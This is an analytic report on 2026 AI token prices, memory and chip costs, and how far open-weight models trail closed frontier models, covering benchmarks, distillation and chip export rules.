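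The small actors in this case are academic research groups, which need to test the latest models rather than last year's. Gundlach and colleagues say the cost has made some evaluations unaffordable for these groups and left much of the work to private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only part of their data.

Among businesses, the balance between price and use changed during 2026. Woolf reports that, according to figures from Vercel, a company that routes requests to AI models, the average cost per token in October was 43% of its April level, while total spending rose. But in *The AI boom has a new complication*, Phillips (2026) reports that spending by business customers of Ramp, a firm that manages company expenses, was flat in August and September even as they used more tokens.

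EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives a later example but doesn't name its data source. Customers bought 79% more tokens in November than in October and spent 8% more, even though the average price fell 39%. A month earlier, spending had grown 40%.

Customers can keep their bills from growing. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, said that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending most, and that a fairly cheap model can get a lot of work done. The firm whose bill doubled could slow its spending by sending its simpler jobs to a cheaper model.

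### The pause in 2026 and the cuts that followed

In Zhu's main index, the price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 56% between January and December 2025, then rose by about 5% by July 2026. The uncertainty interval for the later change runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. Zhu excluded August because the source of the prices changed that month, replacing nearly all the listings. Including August would make the index fall sharply, but the median change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August.

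DeepSeek's price rise took effect on 16 August. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, gives these prices per million output tokens:

| Model | Before | New off-peak price | New peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

DeepSeek's peak and off-peak prices for both models each rose to about 2.3 times their previous level. Mozilla describes the increase as 2.3- to 4.6-fold, but the upper figure compares the new peak price with the old off-peak one. According to HKCNA, DeepSeek was already charging double at peak hours before the change. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably. Even at the peak rate, V4-Flash cost less than a thirtieth as much per output token as Claude Fable 5.

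The American companies were moving the other way. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task shows that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Woolf points out. More cuts followed in August and September, some of them through new versions of the same product. These are Woolf's prices per million output tokens:

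| Product line | Price in June or July 2026 | Price at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $6.00 | $0.50 |
| OpenAI Sol | $30.00 | $10.00 |
| Anthropic Opus | $25.00 | $20.00 |
| Anthropic Fable | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The most expensive line kept its price, except that cached reading became cheaper, but buyers could soon get the same level of capability for less. Woolf rates Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September at $20, above Fable 5.1, released three weeks earlier at $50. Buyers who wanted the best model on sale saw little change in the output price, while those who needed a fixed capability could save more than half by switching. The pause in Zhu's index therefore seems to have ended soon after the period its data covers, although no comparable index yet covers the autumn.

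Average prices also fell steeply. The data company Silicon Data's index dropped below $1 per million tokens in October, 54% below its late-May peak, and Ramp's index was 48% below its February peak. Both indexes average the prices of the tokens customers buy, so they fall when customers choose cheaper models or use more cached text, even if no provider changes a price. This makes them poor measures of the price of a fixed capability.

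List prices of existing models hardly changed overall in November. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) tracked 374 paid models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and found that 83% kept the same price all month. The rest had 129 price cuts and 123 rises between them, and about half of these changes returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days. A buyer who stayed with the same model probably saw no change in price, much as in Zhu's data for earlier months.

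### Memory and chips become more expensive

The hardware costs behind token prices were rising. The main cause is a shortage of DRAM, the working memory in computers, and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a faster kind that sits next to the processor in AI chips. Matsuoka puts memory at 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Matsuoka. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) reports rises of about 80% and 40% in the next two quarters. Together, these increases would make DRAM nearly five times as expensive as in late 2025, though the two sources may not cover quite the same products. The market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that memory and storage chips will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in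 2026 and 68% in 2027.

DRAM price growth has since slowed. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that TrendForce estimates a fourth-quarter rise of 10–15%, or 15–20% with HBM included. TrendForce expects smaller rises each quarter in 2027, ending at 0–5%, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Those forecasts add up to a further rise of 8–31% over the year.

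*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects shipments to keep growing as manufacturers expand.

Renting chips has also become more expensive. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that the spot rent for Nvidia's B200 was 28% higher in November than in May, while two-year contracts cost 14% more. EconoTimes also reports that rents for the older A100 and H100 rose in November. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, so the rise may not be universal or lasting.

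If chip rents rose while token prices fell, cheaper hardware cannot explain the autumn's price cuts. But a more efficient model lets the same chip produce more tokens per hour, and Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 takes less computation to serve than Opus 5. The two prices alone therefore don't support Phillips's conclusion that AI companies are selling at a growing loss. Some of the cuts may still have come out of the companies' margins, and those cuts would be hard to sustain if hardware stayed expensive.

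Matsuoka's paper considers two scenarios for 2026–2030, one in which memory prices return to normal from 2028 and one in which they stay high through 2030. It measures the cost of moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data from memory to processor, because this movement limits how fast a model can write. Under the paper's assumptions, an H100 that its owner has already written off costs about 32 cents an hour in electricity and operations, or 5.4 cents per petabyte. A new GB300, which is much faster, costs about $2.76 an hour, including about $2.36 towards the purchase. That is 17.4 cents per petabyte, 3.2 times as much as the H100.

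In both scenarios, this disadvantage narrows to about 1.9-fold in 2027, then widens as established operators finish paying for newer machines. It reaches about threefold if memory prices return to normal and more than fourfold if they stay high. These figures assume particular chip prices, a four-year write-off period and a certain level of machine use. Large models may also run poorly on old chips with little memory. If the assumptions hold, a small state that buys its first AI machines during the shortage will have much higher costs than the companies that rent out older machines.

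## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Only open-weight models give a buyer a copy that nobody can withdraw, and they trail the best closed models. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from two to ten months. Much of this variation comes from differences in how catching up is defined and in whether developers could have prepared for the tests. About six months is a reasonable working figure for general use. The lag is often shorter on well-known public tests and longer on tests that developers have not seen.

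### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag by picking a level, such as 60% on a benchmark or 150 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and calculating the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has the highest score of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's table from the end of May, at 151.6. The first closed model to score at least that much was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. The best closed model before it, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.2. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days behind, or about five months.

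A slightly different choice of level gives a very different lag, because scores move in jumps:

| ECI level | First closed model to reach it | First open-weight model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150.0 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 256 days |
| 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 153 days |
| 153.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | None by 28 May 2026 | 191 days and rising |

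A backward-looking lag is how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's level. It was 153 days for Kimi K2.6 on its release date. A forward-looking lag is the time from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it. Kimi K3, with a score of 157.3, had matched Gemini 3 Pro by 16 July, so that lag was at most 240 days.

Someone deciding whether to wait for a downloadable equivalent of today's best closed model needs to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long open models will take to match it. Nobody can measure that lag until they do. Averaging the lags only for closed models that have already been matched would make recent lags look too short, because it would leave out the models that take longest to match. Most researchers therefore report backward-looking lags.

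Even a backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. By 28 May, Kimi K2.6 was 191 days behind. Some estimates give the lag on the day of a release, when it is shortest, while others average it over all the days between releases.

### When months and points disagree

On 20 April, the best closed model in Epoch's table was GPT-5.4 Pro, 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the capability gap to 7.8 points but increased the time lag by only three days.

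If the frontier rose at a steady rate, each measure would follow from the other:

capability gap = rate at which the frontier rises × lag

At the recent rate of about 14 ECI points a year, a lag of 153 days corresponds to 5.9 points, close to the actual gap on 20 April. But the frontier rises in steps, so one large step can open a wide gap while the lag still looks short.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test that scores models on the share of known issues they find. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%, almost the same as the 51.9% found by Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, found 77.4%. It also found more distinct issues (555) than six open-weight models combined (526). A buyer told only that GLM-5.3 matches a closed model from September would not expect it to trail another from the same week by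 26 points.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a milder example, using the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's composite of many tests. In mid-June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The leader at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### How close counts as equal

Benchmark scores contain error, so researchers have to decide how close two models' scores must be to count as equal. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. For instance, it counted DeepSeek-V2 as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

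Epoch found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months across the range of index levels that both had reached between January 2023 and October 2025. The 90% interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch's summary gives the lag as three months. The capability gap averaged seven points, with an interval of 0 to 14, but it varied a great deal. It disappeared temporarily in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

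For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

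Under this rule, the average lag is four months. If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag is six months. The 5% rule favors the open-weight model, and does so most when the data are poor, because a model with a very uncertain score can more easily come out ahead by chance.

Six months also fits better than four with Epoch's own figure for the capability gap, which averaged eight points over the same period (90% interval 7 to 11). The frontier rises 14 points a year, so it takes nearly seven months to rise eight points and rises less than five points in four months. The four-month figure is therefore best read as an estimate of the lag that resolves doubts in favor of open-weight models.

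Epoch notes that its May estimate of four months is slightly longer than its October estimate. This is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the October estimate averages over index levels while the May estimate averages over days, and the October interval easily includes four months.

### Public and private tests

A developer may train a model, by accident or on purpose, on a public benchmark's questions or on very similar tasks. This is much harder with a private benchmark, because the organisation that runs it keeps the questions secret.

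In the spring of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. These figures are based on about 110 crossings of score thresholds, most set at steps of five percentage points. Each lag is dated to the open-weight model's release. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since.

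Some of the private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, for example, and companies with closed models may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers submitted them to those models. Both would help closed models, so the estimated lag of eight to ten months may be somewhat too high.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar difference in a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed itself to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly. These are some of the scores:

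| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

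DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the other models on most of the public tests and far behind on the two that its developers could not freely study. Training for the tests may explain part of this difference, but the difficulty of the tests seems to matter too. The science and mathematics tests are nearly saturated, so they could not show a large gap even if one existed. CAISI's set of hard security challenges is public, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 32% on it, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

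CAISI combines the results into one scale much as the ECI does, but uses individual tasks rather than whole benchmarks. On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The eight-month figure strictly compares American and Chinese models, and CAISI finds that the American frontier has tended to lead by about that much. The lag was shorter for the next model CAISI examined, GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind.

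Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, they scored 42% and 61%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse there than even the older Opus 4.6.

Bad hosting could also make open-weight models look weaker on private tests. Testers often run an open-weight model through another company's service to keep their questions away from the developer. The host may misconfigure the model or serve a subtly worse version, and the tester may never notice.

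This cannot explain CAISI's results. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the models on servers it controlled, and checked that it could reproduce the developers' published scores on public tests. The set-up did matter, though, as mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt recommended by Z.ai.

### Lags on particular kinds of work

Benchmarks of either kind may be a poor guide to how a model will do in a particular job. *Archi* (2026) describes an AI assistant for operations at CMS, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. The best open-weight model in its comparison, from Alibaba's Qwen family, matched GPT-5.3, which was about four months old, but performed worse than GPT-5.5. A human panel judged its answers correct and useful on average. For a job like this, users may not need anything better than a four-month-old closed model.

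Other skills show longer lags. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

The capability gap also varies by task. In September, Mozilla reported that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. On a comparison of professional knowledge work, Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual formula means Fable 5 would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons.

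The difference was larger for very long documents. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. The regional hospital would want to know this before giving an open-weight model decades of a patient's notes, but it could not learn it from an overall lag in months.

### Missing, lucky and unreleased models

Missing test results can also make an estimate of the lag wrong. In October 2025, Epoch warned that several recent open-weight models lacked enough results for an ECI score, which left the May version of DeepSeek-R1 as the highest-scoring open-weight model. In a later Epoch table, a Qwen model from July 2025 scores 145.8, above that version's 142.2.

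On the day the Qwen model came out, open-weight models were 100 days behind closed ones, counting back to the release of OpenAI's o3. If the Qwen model is left out, the lag on that day more than doubles to 220 days, counting back to the older o1. The May 2026 table is similarly incomplete, because it has no ECI score for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Luck can distort the lag in the other direction. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored slightly above its true ability, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a model just below a threshold has a one-in-five chance of scoring above it by luck. If a benchmark includes five closed models at that level, the chance that at least one crosses is 67%. If it includes only one open-weight model at that level, the chance is 20%. Benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models tend to cross too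 early and the measured lag is too long.

None of these estimates counts models that the leading companies have built but not released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Claude Fable 5, they suggest a delay of about 114 days, assuming the underlying model was ready in mid-February 2026.

If a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, an open-weight model that trails the public frontier by three months is seven months behind what the company's own staff can use. Open-weight developers also finish their models some time before release, so the gap between the two companies' staff may be smaller. The public frontier is the right comparison for the two-person software firm, which competes with other customers rather than with OpenAI or Anthropic, but it may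 be the wrong one for a small state worried about what a foreign government might have.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier and colleagues, who work at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that open-weight models are catching up faster each time. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because old tests can't separate new models. They ran most of the tests themselves and served the open-weight models on the hardware and software of the time. They then measured how long it took an open-weight model to match a closed model from the start of each era:

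| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months, if the later time is half as long |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

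They conclude that the time has halved with each era, but that depends on starting the latest era with Claude Opus 4.5. They chose it because many experts date reliable AI agents from its release, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. Measured against GPT-5.2, the time fell by about 30%, from 8.5 months to six. Three eras are also very little evidence for a trend.

Each of these lags runs from the release of one closed model until an open-weight model matched it, and the leaders kept releasing new models in the meantime. Cloutier and colleagues put the average time between leading releases at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. At those rates, matching the first closed model took a little over two release intervals in each of the first two eras, and about three or four in the third. Open-weight models reach a given level sooner than they used to, but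 the leaders have made at least as many new releases by then as before.

Their scores also don't show which model is more useful. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, yet the firm's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

Mozilla estimates the lag from METR's task horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It finds that the best closed models' horizon is 1.74 times as long as that of the best open-weight models, and that the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is the time the closed models needed to grow by that ratio:

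lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If a closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, the ratio implies a horizon of about seven hours for an open-weight model. Mozilla concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over 12. This treats the horizon as a cut-off, but each model will fail at some tasks shorter than its horizon and succeed at some longer ones.

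Mozilla also finds that the open-weight models' horizon doubles every 3.9 months, faster than the closed models'. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and small errors in either rate would change that estimate substantially.

### A forecast for 3 December 2026

The date given by an earlier projection of this kind has already arrived. Around June 2026, Dborin (2026) plotted the backward-looking lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December.

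Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the title entirely seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag barely changed over the whole period, at just under five months. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures, the lag had grown moderately.

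*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model on 3 December, with a score of 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

The comparison is not exact, because Raschka used a different index, the Progress Index. He chose it because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, which makes that index unsuitable for comparing models over several years. The Intelligence Index may have shown a smaller gap that day, but it would be surprising if it had shown none. Mozilla reports that on 1 September the top four models on the Intelligence Index were all closed, and the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader.

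A lag of three months is closer to Dborin's flat five than to zero, but a single day cannot establish that the lag is flat. Raschka's figures for the day on which each model's weights became public show how irregular it is:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

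The first of these came out in July 2024 and the last in December 2026, and they show no steady decline in the lag. A straight line is also a strange model for a lag, because it doesn't stop at zero. Dborin's line, extended for another year, would have put open-weight models well ahead of closed ones.

Raschka's figures also show that the lag depends on which models a buyer is willing to use. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model on 3 December, and Claude Fable 5 had reached the same score 177 days earlier. A ministry limited to American open-weight models was therefore nearly six months behind the public frontier, compared with three months for one that could use Kimi K3.1 Pro.

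A buyer's delays add to the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. If a hospital started testing that day and needed three months, the model would be about five months behind by the time doctors used it.

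## What keeps open-weight models close behind, and what could end it

A hospital that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets AI that is at most a few months behind the frontier, but it could not have built the model and cannot build the successor it will want next year. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon make the leading open-weight models. Small actors stay close to the frontier only while companies like these can keep up with it and choose to publish their weights.

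The final training run can cost less than the experiments that precede it. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If a rented H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the run takes about four million chip-hours and costs about $10 million, which the small state could probably afford. But its engineers would first have to run experiments to work out how to train the model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as those two companies combined.

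### Copying the leaders' methods

To stay close behind, a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power has to get more out of each chip than they do. A new method that doubles everyone's efficiency doesn't narrow the tenfold gap, so the company has to gain more from new methods than the leaders do.

Much of the know-how is public. Moonshot published a technical report and parts of its software infrastructure along with Kimi K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that Chinese companies benefit greatly from building on one another's published work. According to his newsletter, Interconnects, one part of Kimi K3, which relates each word to earlier ones using less computation, comes from research from late 2024, much of it academic. By mid-2026, Alibaba and Nvidia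 were using related designs. Moonshot estimates that its changes since Kimi K2, including better data and training methods, make its models about 2.5 times as efficient at turning computation into capability.

Followers can also learn from a product whose maker publishes little, because its release shows that it can be built. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. Researchers who change employers also take methods with them.

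But the leaders also read the followers' papers and hire their researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. A follower that knows exactly what to do still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold difference in computation.

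Followers avoid paying for some of the leaders' failed experiments. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks this explains a good part of the Chinese companies' efficiency. These companies have also had fewer customers to serve, which left more of their chips free for training. That advantage shrinks when a model becomes popular, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after it launched Kimi K3.

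### Distillation

To distil a model, developers have a strong "teacher" model answer many questions, keep the good answers, and train their own "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a cheaper model translate them, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Distillation appeals to developers because they pay for an answer once and can reuse it in training.

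Distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's answers, usually perform worse than that model, and smaller ones fall further behind. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on the GPQA science exam. Among Qwen models trained on its answers, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, the one with 7 billion 49.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion 33.8%. Distilled models can also do well on a few benchmarks but worse elsewhere, particularly on tasks that need broad knowledge. Distillation also can't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks itself and learns from the results. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less.

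Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped the followers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert thinks it contributed little to Kimi K3.

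Kimi K3's hacking results are some evidence for the official's view. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 averaged 32% and the leading American models 76%, a much wider gap than on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks requests for help with advanced attacks, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about such attacks.

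The next Kimi model makes this explanation less convincing. Kimi K3 scored 33% on a hacking test for which Moonshot reports results, and three months later a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 90.5%. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), both models have the same base, and the main difference is that K3.1 Pro had far more reinforcement learning. Moonshot may have put little effort into K3's hacking skills.

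A better test is what happens when the leading developers make distillation harder. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reports that its new safeguards cut by 90–99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders can extract. One safeguard stops customers from altering the record of a conversation, which some had done to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic applies it to all API accounts using Claude Fable 5.2, but on older models such as Fable 5.1, only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

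Such safeguards seem to have slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November, partly because of the safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). If these anonymous accounts are right, distillation matters more than Lambert thinks. But a block by two companies won't slow these labs for long if other companies sell access to models that are nearly as good.

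### A tenth of the training computation

Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored almost as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch AI's estimates, it took about an eleventh of the training computation:

| Model | Release | ECI (range) | Training operations | Epoch's confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
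| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

Both computation figures are uncertain, especially the one for GPT-5. If GPT-5 took half as much computation as Epoch estimates and Kimi K2.5 took twice its estimated amount, the ratio would fall from 11 to just under three.

An elevenfold saving is also too large for general progress in algorithms to explain. At the rate Tadepalli uses, about 2.5-fold a year, it would take more than two and a half years. Part of the difference may come from distillation, since the student's total leaves out the computation used to train the teacher model. Moonshot may also have tuned its model to benchmarks, or OpenAI may have used its computation less efficiently. The size of the saving depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5 and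 took more than 80 times as much computation, again by a speculative estimate.

The longer-term fall is easier to trust. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, and it scored 126. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took about a fifth as many and scored 142. As the computation needed for a given level falls, more companies can afford to train a model that reaches it.

Small actors gain more from this as users of models than as makers. By the time a small state can afford to train a model at a given level, it can download a much better one for free. It might still train its own because it wants to control what goes into the model, or because existing models handle its language badly.

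### Companies that stop publishing

Alibaba had usually offered its largest models only through its own service, but in August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters, as it had promised in July. In November it launched a successor of the same size, Qwen4-Max, but did not publish the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba plans to publish only smaller models from the new family, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). The two-person software firm can rent Qwen4-Max for $1.50 per million input tokens, but the small state cannot get its own copy.

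Other companies have also changed their minds about publishing weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in 2024 arguing for open models, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only as a service. Baidu did the opposite and began publishing weights after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

If one company stops publishing open-weight models, the lag need not grow much, because it depends on the best model that anyone still publishes. Without Moonshot's models, the lag on 3 December 2026 would have been at most 177 days, the lag of Amazon's Ergo, instead of about three months. The supply of nearly current models would end only if several companies stopped publishing at about the same time.

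Delays between launching a model and publishing its weights have mattered less. Moonshot published the weights 11 days after launching Kimi K3 and 12 days after launching Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai also delayed the weights for GLM-5.3 but had published them by mid-October, when Epoch AI ranked the model first among open-weight models for cyber skills.

A developer can also weaken a model before publishing it. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The published model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. If developers weaken their models further in future, open-weight models could keep pace in most fields but fall well behind in a few. Someone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power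 might be able to train the missing skills back in.

### Chips and laws

Chinese developers have been able to use advanced American chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. Since 19 November, American rules have required a licence to supply such chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s.

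Under the assumptions used earlier, Kimi K2.5's final training run alone would take more than seven months on 750 H100s. A developer could rent chips from several centres, but it also needs chips for experiments, and its newer models are larger.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive around mid-2027. If nobody published a better open-weight model than Kimi K3.1 Pro before 1 July 2027, the lag would reach about ten months.

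New releases could easily keep open-weight models close behind. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models roughly three or four times its size. Z.ai has also switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, and Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe.

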